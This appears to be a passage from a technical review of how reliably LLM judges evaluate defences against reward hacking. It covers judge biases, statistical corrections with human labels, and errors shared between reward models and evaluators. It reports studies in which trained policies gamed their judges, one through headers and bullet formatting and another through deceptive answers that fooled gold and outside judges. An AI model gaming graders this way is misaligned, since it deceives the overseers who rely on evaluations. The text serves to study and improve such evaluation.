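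Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if the judge and the person each gave every verdict as often as they do now, but independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so the judge in the example scores 0.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tried several ways of prompting five judges on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark with human verdicts. The best result came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to score five criteria and reason step by step, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. It agreed with people on 71.0% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.549. These figures imply chance agreement of about 36%, which is plausible with three possible verdicts (either answer or a tie). The same procedure raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 percentage points, so agreement depends on the prompt as well as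 the model.

Newer models score in the same range. GPT-5.2 matched 68.3% of human preferences between pairs of models in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026). In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five judges from 2026 on 439 pairs from public preference datasets. The judges picked the preferred answer 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 56% and 65% for two judges from 2024. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rejected answers may have been just as good. On another set, where GPT-4-Turbo had written one answer to be less clear than the other, the 2026 judges scored 94% to 98%. Agreement depends heavily on how much the answers differ, and a policy trained with a defence may write answers much like those of an otherwise identical policy trained without it.

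Disagreement among people limits how often a judge can agree with them, just as it limits a reward model's accuracy. For annotators like the InstructGPT contractors, the limit is 84%. A judge that agrees with people 70% of the time may therefore be about as good as another annotator.

A judge that often agrees with people can still give unreliable win rates, because its errors may all favour the same policy. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with agreement $r$ can misstate an average score by as much as $1 - r$ in either direction. If a judge with 80% agreement gives a win rate of 0.60, the true value could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.80.

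### Known biases and their size

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish judgment errors from judgment biases. A judge makes an error when it misjudges the quality of an answer, for example by accepting 7 as the square root of 36. It has a bias if its verdicts shift systematically with something irrelevant to the task, such as a confident tone. Errors that affect both policies equally pull a win rate towards 0.5. A bias pushes the win rate towards the policy with more of the favoured trait, and defences often change traits such as length and formatting on purpose.

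Soumik measured biases on pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with the trait being tested minus the share for the other answer, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

| Judge | Markdown formatting over plain prose | Longer answer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
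| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

A bias score $b$ corresponds to a win rate of $(1 - b)/2$ for the answer without the trait. If a defence removed all Markdown and left the content unchanged, its win rate would be about 0.12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 0.45 with GPT-4o. Formatting seems to influence people much less than it influences most of the judges. Two annotators who judged 30 of these pairs chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but the gap is large for most of the judges.

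*Position* bias has shrunk in newer judges. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two answers and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt again. Swapping changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the two judges from 2024. One of those older judges was GPT-4o, in which Soumik found almost no position bias. But Soumik's test showed the judge two identical answers and accepted a tie, which makes it easier to avoid favouring a position. Judging in both orders therefore remains a sensible precaution.

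The effect of *length* has partly reversed. All five of the 2026 judges penalised better answers when Lukassen and colleagues padded them, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. The newer judges may still reward substance, since the judges in Soumik's test preferred a complete answer to a truncated one 88% to 100% of the time. A defence that shortens answers could therefore score worse with one judge and better with another, even if people have no preference.

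Emotional tone and invented citations still sway judges about as much as they did in 2024. The tests may overstate the effect of tone, because the model that rewrote the answers to sound emotional may also have made them less clear.

Evidence on whether judges favour their own family is mixed. When Soumik's judges compared answers from Gemini and Claude, they did not consistently prefer their own family's answers. Lukassen and colleagues tested a related cue by labelling one answer with the name of a famous model, and none of the 2026 judges favoured the labelled answer. Since judges differ so much, a developer who wants to use a judge from the policy's own family should test that judge.

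### Answers shaped by optimization

These agreement figures come from ordinary answers, but a test of a defence uses answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes how different the results can be.

Su trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer, and the model received a reward of 1 when GPT-4o judged the answer correct. GPT-4o also graded the model on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, not used in training. At around step 400, the share of SimpleQA answers graded correct rose from about 5% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs in the experiment showed a similar rise.

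To check the grades, Su searched the answers for the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o graded 31.3% of answers correct, but only 6.7% of all answers contained either. About 85% of the answers graded correct contained neither. Su doesn't explain in the post why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve. The policy had learned to write longer answers with headers, bold text, bullet points and sections titled "Key context".

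Su's percentages imply the following counts.

| GPT-4o's verdict | Reference answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Present | 7 | 7 |
| Correct | Absent | 1 | 40 |
| Incorrect | Present | 5 | 3 |
| Incorrect | Absent | 137 | 100 |

The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the text search on 96% of answers before training and 71% afterwards. The search can miss a correct answer that is worded differently, but that is unlikely to explain why the number of answers accepted by the judge but not by the search rose from one to 40. A developer who had checked the judge only on the starting model's answers would have had good reason to trust it.

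Repeating the test would not have exposed the problem. Su ran the judge five times on the trained policy's answers, and the share graded correct stayed between 32% and 34%. GPT-4o had the smallest formatting bias of the five judges in Soumik's pairwise test, yet here formatting was enough to change its verdicts. When Su had GPT-4o add headers and bullets to the starting model's answers without changing their content, the share graded correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. (This assumes that the rewriting really did leave the content alone.)

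Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and has not seen the exploit since. But the exploit had appeared in only one of 16 runs, so another 16 runs with the old prompt would have a 36% chance of not showing it. GPT-4o also supplied both the reward and the test score, which is the extreme case of an evaluator sharing the reward model's flaws.

A judge can also become less accurate even when nobody is optimizing against it. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three language models as judges, using three training methods for each. The judges learned to pick the correct solution from pairs of right and wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems. Some trained on solutions from older, weaker models, and others on solutions from newer, stronger ones.

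All nine judges trained on older models' answers did worse on newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on newer models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on the same test pairs, so the judges trained on older answers were missing something they could have learned. The drop was not just because newer models' mistakes are harder to spot. Judges trained on newer answers did fairly well on older ones, scoring between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above judges trained on the older answers. Most judges also did worse on questions that were not in their training data, by up to 10 points.

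These declines are small compared with the one in Su's experiment, perhaps because none of the models writing the answers had been trained against the judges. They still matter when a defence's claimed gain is only a few points. A fine-tuned judge needs checking again whenever the policies change.

### Correcting the win rate with error rates

A small sample of human labels can correct a judge's win rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. Leaving ties aside, let $p$ be the share of prompts on which people prefer the defended policy's answer. The judge's *sensitivity* is how often it picks the defended policy's answer when people prefer that answer. Its *specificity* is how often it picks the undefended policy's answer when people prefer that one. The observed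 win rate combines justified wins with mistaken ones:

$$\text{observed} = p \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1 - p)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Suppose the judge reports a win rate of 0.60 and has a sensitivity of 0.80. The true win rate then depends on the specificity.

| Specificity | Agreement with people (%) | True win rate |
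|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80 | 0.67 |
| 0.65 | 73 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 60 | 0.33 |

With a specificity of 0.80, the judge makes errors at the same rate in both directions, and the correction moves the win rate further from 0.5. With a specificity of 0.50, the defended policy actually loses two comparisons out of three. This could happen if the defence gave answers a layout that biases the judge in their favour but doesn't matter to people.

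The judge's verdicts alone can't show which row applies, so the developer needs human labels on answers from the policies being compared. Su's counts show how labels on only the starting model's answers can mislead. If the text search stands in for human labels, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 99% on those answers. Correcting the trained policy's score of 31.3% with these rates gives 53%, but the true figure is 6.7%. The correction makes the estimate worse because specificity had fallen to 71% on the trained policy's answers.

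*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar failure without any training against the judge. Two models answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, so their true accuracy was known. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49).

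The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The denominator of the formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. A small denominator magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator for each model as a warning sign. In a pairwise test of a defence, reusing error rates from an earlier checkpoint or another defence would be the equivalent mistake.

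Even with the right labels, the corrected estimate can be noisier than one that ignores the judge. In the middle row of the table, a developer with 200 human labels and unlimited judge verdicts would get a corrected win rate with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Averaging the 200 human labels alone would give a margin of about 7 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than human labels alone. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must be above about 85%, and even then the correction helps only for win rates near 0.5. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The older GPT-4.1-mini met it on a different benchmark, AlpacaEval. If each label is one person's vote and people disagree as often as the InstructGPT contractors did, the ceiling of 84% is just below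 the roughly 85% required.

### Combining human labels with judge verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same labels differently. It takes the judge's average over many prompts and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labelled ones:

$$\hat{W} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (h_k - j_k)$$

Here $j$ is the judge's score for the defended policy on a prompt (1, ½ or 0), and $h$ is the human score. The first sum covers $N$ prompts without human labels, and the second covers $n$ prompts with them. Suppose the judge gives a win rate of 0.60 on 2,000 unlabelled prompts. On 200 labelled prompts, it gives 0.58 and people give 0.50. The estimate is then 0.60 − (0.58 − 0.50) = 0.52.

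*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that for win-or-lose verdicts this estimate is unbiased at any sample size, however inaccurate the judge is. For this to hold, the labelled prompts must come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, with answers from the same two policies.

Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate formula because it remains valid when the share of wins differs between the labelled sample and the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. This makes it useful to a developer with an old set of labels. In a test of a defence, drawing the labelled prompts at random from the test prompts is safer, because it meets the requirement of prediction-powered inference, whereas a judge's error rates may differ from one policy to another.

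Whether the judge saves any labels depends on the variance of the estimate,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(j)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h - j)}{n}.$$

Judge verdicts are cheap, so $N$ can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The judge then helps only if the second term is smaller than $\mathrm{Var}(h)/n$, the variance from using the human labels alone. For a win rate near 0.5 without ties, $\mathrm{Var}(h)$ is about 0.25. If the judge's errors are balanced, $\mathrm{Var}(h - j)$ equals the share of prompts on which judge and person disagree, so the judge must agree with people more than 75% of the time to help. GPT-5.2 agrees 68% of the time, so using it would make the estimate noisier than using only the human labels.

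A tuned version solves this problem by giving the judge less weight:

$$\hat{W}_\lambda = \bar{h}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{j}_N - \bar{j}_n)$$

The bars are averages over the $n$ labelled or $N$ unlabelled prompts. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the previous formula, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. With the best $\lambda$ and a very large $N$, the estimate's variance is $1 - \rho^2$ times what it would be with human labels alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and judge scores. The table shows how many human labels a developer would need for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, if the win rate is near 0.5 and the judge's errors are balanced.

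| Judge's agreement with people (%) | Correlation $\rho$ | Human labels needed | Saving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 384 | – |
| 72 | 0.44 | 310 | 19 |
| 80 | 0.60 | 246 | 36 |
| 85.4 | 0.71 | 192 | 50 |
| 90 | 0.80 | 138 | 64 |

At 85.4% agreement, the error-rate correction does only as well as human labels alone, while the tuned estimator halves the number of labels needed. The tuned estimator also did better in Fiedler's biology test, where it correctly ranked Gemma ahead. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its 95% interval, from 5.9 to 23.7 points, narrowly missed the true lead of 4.8. When the judge is that poor, the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, so a small or unlucky sample can still make it inaccurate.

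Most of these methods also assume that the developer doesn't use earlier votes to decide what to label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the methods to rankings where earlier votes determine which pair of models people compare next.

Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, no debiasing method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives. The proof assumes binary human and judge scores, a random sample of human labels and an unbiased estimate. A slightly weaker version allows continuous judge scores. A method that tolerates some bias could use fewer labels, but the developer would then have to trust that the judge's errors are small.

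To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge grades 90% of its answers correctly. Even if the judge catches every wrong answer, its errors lead it to reject an equal number of right ones, so half of its "incorrect" verdicts are false alarms. In this case, the judge saves 44% of the labels. The saving approaches 50% as both accuracies approach 100%.

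Weak judges can rank strong models in reverse order. This happens on yes-or-no questions if every model correctly answers all the questions the judge would get right. The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where it marks right answers as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

In experiments on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings of more than half, and only when the strongest models available judged much weaker ones. Researchers usually have to show that a new defence works on a policy close to the state of the art, and the judge is unlikely to be much stronger than such a policy.

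## Evaluators that share the reward model's flaws

A *shared flaw* is an error that the reward model and the evaluator make in the same direction. For example, both might overrate long answers because both were trained on judgements from people who overrate them. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates, so the evaluator compares answers with unusually large amounts of the trait it misjudges.

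Evaluator noise does less damage than a flaw shared with the reward model. Noise pulls the win rate towards 0.5, but with enough prompts the better policy's win rate is still measurably above 0.5. Adding prompts doesn't remove the bias from a shared flaw; it only makes the biased estimate more precise.

### How a good defence can lose

Write the training reward $r$ and the evaluator's score $e$ as

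$$r = q + s + t, \qquad e = q + s + u.$$

Here $q$ is the answer's true quality, $s$ is the error that the reward model and the evaluator share, $t$ is the reward model's private error and $u$ is the evaluator's own noise. Suppose the four terms are independent and normally distributed around zero across a policy's answers to a prompt, with a variance of 1 for $q$ and 0.5 each for $s$ and $t$.

Best-of-16 sampling picks the answer with the highest $r$. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. The variance of $r$ is 2, so the chosen answer has an average reward of $1.766 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.50$. Each term contributes in proportion to its variance, so quality contributes 1.25 and the two errors contribute 0.62 each. The evaluator's score includes the quality and the shared error, so it rises by 1.87. The evaluator's own noise averages zero because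 the selection didn't depend on it.

The next comparison is between a defence that removes the private error and one that removes the shared error. The win rates are approximate. They leave out $u$ and are calculated on the assumption that each policy draws its own 16 answers.

| Training reward | True gain in quality | Gain reported by the evaluator | True win rate over no defence (%) | Evaluator's win rate over no defence (%) |
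|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q + s + t$ (no defence) | 1.25 | 1.87 | – | – |
| $q + s$ (private error removed) | 1.44 | 2.16 | 57 | 61 |
| $q + t$ (shared error removed) | 1.44 | 1.44 | 57 | 37 |

The two defences improve quality equally. The evaluator somewhat overstates the benefit of removing the private error, and it ranks the policy without the shared error below the undefended one. Adding noise with a variance of 0.5 to each evaluator score would change the 61% to 58% and the 37% to 40%, weakening both results without reversing either.

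This evaluator would pass the usual checks. If we again leave out $u$, the earlier formula for accuracy implies that it would pick the better of two ordinary answers 80% of the time, which is as good as many current judges. The reward model would do so 75% of the time.

The reversal occurs for any variances, as long as the evaluator shares some error with the reward model. If the shared error has variance $a$ and the private error has variance $b$, the evaluator's reported gain is proportional to $(1+a)/\sqrt{1+a+b}$ without a defence and to $1/\sqrt{1+b}$ once a defence has removed the shared error. The first expression is larger for every positive $a$. An error that is only partly shared can also hide the defence's benefit. With the variances in the example, the defence looks useless once the evaluator's score contains 31% of $s$, although such an evaluator would pick the better of two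 ordinary answers 93% of the time.

Real errors may depend on quality or take extreme values more often than normally distributed errors do. A real defence usually removes only part of an error and may reduce quality. Reinforcement learning can also push a policy much further than best-of-16 does. With independent normal errors, quality never falls, so the example shows how an evaluator can rank defences wrongly but not how hacking makes answers worse.

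Ratings from people can show how large the shared error is. Suppose that two people rate each answer on the same scale as $r$ and $e$, and that their errors are independent of each other and of everything else. If their ratings are $h_1$ and $h_2$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r - h_1,\; e - h_2) = \mathrm{Var}(s).$$

Using the same person's rating in both differences would overstate the shared error, because that person's mistakes would appear in both. The estimate also misses any error that both raters share with the reward model and the evaluator. If all four overrate length, the bias looks like agreement about quality.

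### How often models make the same mistakes

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models share more errors when they are built on the same pretrained model. Their 25 reward models for each task and model size were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. But when one of them picked the best of several answers, others built on the same pretrained model rated its picks considerably higher than those from other pretraining runs did, and this difference persisted in larger models.

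Eisenstein and colleagues scored their trained policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen that data. The PaLM 2 evaluations showed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as the policies moved away from their starting point. The researchers concluded that an evaluator trained on the reward model's data can overstate how good a policy is.

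One error that remained despite Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles was a habit of answering in lists. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training with an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. The researchers cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for cases far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Training moves the policy towards those distant answers, and an evaluator trained on the same data is likely to misjudge them too.

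Models from different companies share errors as well. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of the excess, since two models that both gave the correct answer would be marked wrong for the same choice.

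A regression separated the effect of shared origin from that of accuracy. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often, or about 74% of the time, even if they came from different companies. Origin mattered more on Hugging Face, where sharing both a company and a base architecture added 14 points and the same difference in accuracy added 5.

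Kim and colleagues then treated one model's answers as the answer key for the others, to simulate a judge that has to rely on its own knowledge. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

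Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested the effect with judges that graded written answers. They measured the similarity between two models with a version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects the probability that both choose the same option for how often two independent models of the same accuracy would do so. Without this correction, two accurate models would seem alike just because both are usually right.

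Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects real differences in accuracy, since weak models tend to be unlike strong judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B graded 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

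They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. So even if the newest judges are the most accurate, they may share many blind spots with each other and with reward models built on equally capable models.

### Preference leakage

An evaluator can also share errors with the data that trained the policy. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named for the inflated scores a judge gives a policy when the judge is related to the model that wrote the policy's training data. The policy learns that model's style, and the judge scores the style higher for reasons unrelated to quality.

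To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had three "teacher" models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each teacher's answers. For each pair of students, both of their teachers acted as judges. If a student's win rate is $a$ when its own teacher judges and $b$ when the other teacher does, its leakage is $(a-b)/(a+b)$. The preference leakage score is the average leakage of the two students.

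A score of zero means that the judges' verdicts don't depend on which student they taught. If the students are equally good and the teachers equally biased, a score of 23.6% means that each teacher gives its own student a win rate of about 62%. The table converts the score this way for one pair of teachers, GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B as the student.

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score (%) | Implied win rate for the related student (%) |
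|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 | 62 |
| Data written by the judge's own student, same prompts | 19.3 | 60 |
| Data written by the judge's own student, new prompts | 22.3 | 61 |
| Same family, same series | 8.9 | 54 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 | 51 |

Leakage scores depend on the pair of teachers. They were close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 for both student models, and between 16% and 28% for both pairs that included Gemini. The smallest scores in the table may be noise. When Li and colleagues put a few sample answers in the prompt instead of training on them, the score was −2.7%.

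Reward models usually learn from a stronger model's judgements of answers rather than from text it wrote, which causes less leakage. When the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and the students trained on those choices with DPO, the leakage score was 5.2%. That would add about 3 points to a win rate, still as much as some of the gains researchers claim for defences.

Preference leakage can make a defence look better than it is. Suppose a developer uses GPT-4o to relabel noisy preference data, trains a policy on the result, and has GPT-4o compare it with a policy trained on the original human labels. The policy trained on the relabelled data may win partly because that data reflects GPT-4o's preferences. In the notation above, the defence has added an error that the evaluator shares.

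Judges seem able to favour their students without recognizing them. The three judges did little better than guessing, and often worse, when asked to identify their own students' answers. The students had distinct styles, since a small text classifier correctly identified which of the three wrote an answer 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

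Li and colleagues also tried to correct a GPT-4 judge on comparisons that people had labelled. They measured how much more often its mistakes favoured answers from models trained on GPT-4's output than answers from other models. The difference was 17.8 percentage points at first, and changing the prompt did not reduce it. Adjusting the judge's scores with a held-out set lowered it to 7.3 points.

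### A bias that judges may have in common

Errors shared by all the available judges are harder to detect, because the judges then agree with each other. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a possible case. In the study, 25 language models described their own behaviour in a questionnaire. Then 151 people and three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated samples of what the models wrote. No judge rated a model from its own company.

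One of the traits was responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with users. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. Controlling for length and formatting did not remove the link to the judges' ratings. The judges may therefore share the rated models' idea of a good assistant, which people may not hold. Checking whether the three judges agree could not expose such a bias.

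The evidence for this is thin. It comes from 25 models and a single test with a p-value of 0.04, which Contreras did not correct for the other traits tested. Contreras also could not rule out that people, judges and questionnaires all measured the same thing with different amounts of noise.

In the same data, the judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with the number of words in the answers, while people's ratings had a correlation of 0.44. Noise in people's ratings may explain much of this difference, because each model's average rating from people had an estimated reliability of only 0.31. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, which raises 0.44 to 0.79.

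### The reasoning-judge experiment

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give the clearest example of a shared flaw in training. They asked whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit than one that scores immediately. Reasoning judges do better on judging benchmarks, but few researchers had used them to train policies.

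The experiment follows the gold-model design, with the language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. The gold judge gave answers whole-number scores from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict those scores. They trained the non-reasoning judges to output only the score. They first trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, then used reinforcement learning that gave a higher reward the closer a judge's score was to the gold score.

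The reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge about equally well on 738 test answers. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 100 when agreement is perfect. The largest non-reasoning judge, with 14 billion parameters, scored 87.8. The reasoning judges scored 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion. These figures alone would give a developer little reason to choose one kind over the other.

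They then used the judges' scores as rewards to train three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. During training, which ran for up to 1,200 steps, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 test prompts. Nearly all the policies eventually earned close to the maximum reward from the judge used to train them, but the gold scores went in opposite directions.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score late in training |
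|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Fell |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, without imitation | 85.1 | Fell |
| Reasoning, 8B, without imitation | 86.0 | Fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, with imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, with imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. Giving the non-reasoning judge a rubric that the gold judge wrote for each prompt improved its agreement but not the outcome.

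When policies were trained with the reasoning judges that had imitated the gold judge, their gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the policies' outputs and found that the high scores came from deceptive answers, although by gold score alone the reasoning judges would count as a very successful defence. They inspected more than 100 of the Llama policy's outputs and found the same kind of deception throughout. They repeatedly rewrote the gold judge's instructions to counter this deception, but the judge still failed to detect it.

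The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, when it served as the judge for Arena-Hard. This benchmark uses different prompts and compares pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. On the creative-writing prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% against a baseline of Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and slightly behind o3 (92.4%). On the hard prompts it scored only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, also learned to deceive. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, even with a correction for style.

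The most informative comparison is between two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges, one trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and one trained without imitation. Their agreement scores were 85.9 and 85.1, yet the gold score kept rising with the first and fell with the second. Liu and colleagues conclude that training an effective judge requires access to the gold judge's reasoning. In the terms of the worked example, imitation may have removed much of the judge's private error while leaving, or even adding, errors that it shared with the gold judge. The policy could then raise its reward only by improving or by exploiting the shared errors, and it exploited them. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiment doesn't measure the two kinds of error separately.

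The results have some limits. The policies based on Qwen models did not match the Llama policy's Arena-Hard scores. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models, so the high scores don't show that a judge from another developer would have given high scores too. Still, the test confirmed a gain that did not exist, even though it used a new judge, new prompts and a new format, which made it more independent than the tests in many papers on defences.

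### What the usual remedies leave open

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different model family than the reward model. The judge should also be unrelated to any model that wrote or labelled data for the defence, since leakage was much larger between closely related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) gives another reason. It compared panels of judges from four model families and found that all four favoured answers from their own family, apparently largely because judges favour text they would be likely to write themselves. Soumik's judges showed no consistent preference of this kind, so the effect may depend on the models or the test.

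Using an evaluator from a different model family than the reward model removes errors that come from a shared ancestor or shared labels. It doesn't remove errors that capable models share regardless of who made them, such as those Kim and colleagues found on HELM, or a bias that every developer's models have learned from people.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested panels of three judges built on different models. Their average bias was lower than that of single judges, by 37.0% for sentiment ratings and 34.6% for toxicity ratings. Adding a fourth or fifth judge reduced bias only slightly more, so most of it remained.

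The reason is that judges' errors are correlated. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. As a panel grows, its value approaches $1/\bar\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.34 even an unlimited number of families would be worth only about three votes.

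Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that taking five votes from a small Qwen3 judge on deliberately difficult comparisons raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if the judges' errors had been independent. All the judges in these panels used the same prompt, which may have caused some of the shared errors.

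The number of effective votes describes how well a panel judges a single item. A win rate averages over many prompts, so even mistakes that all the judges share cancel out if they favour each policy equally often. Mistakes that consistently favour one policy bias the win rate, and a majority vote can increase that bias. If a shared flaw leads each of three judges to prefer the worse policy's answer 60% of the time, and their votes are otherwise independent, the majority prefers it 65% of the time.

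Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to remove shared errors by modelling them. Their method treats each judge's score as a mixture of true quality and hidden factors, such as a bias towards verbosity, and estimates the mixture from how the judges' scores vary together. Across 12 benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges' scores.

The method still has to identify which hidden factor is quality, and by default it picks the one that explains most of what the judges' scores have in common. This is reasonable for ordinary answers, but if a policy has been exploiting a flaw the judges share, the strongest common factor in the scores of its answers could be that flaw. If every judge's score combines $q$ and $s$ in the same proportions, no analysis of the scores alone can separate the two. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set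 of human-rated answers when the default is doubtful.

*Reference answers* help with errors of knowledge. The judges in Goel and colleagues' test had to decide from memory whether an answer was right, so they could accept mistakes they would have made themselves. A judge with a reliable reference only needs to check whether two answers match. But in Su's experiment, GPT-4o had a reference answer for every question and still accepted 40 answers out of 150 that did not contain the reference answer. References work better for questions with one right answer than for requests for advice or a story. If a language model wrote the reference, the judge may reward answers that resemble that model's style.

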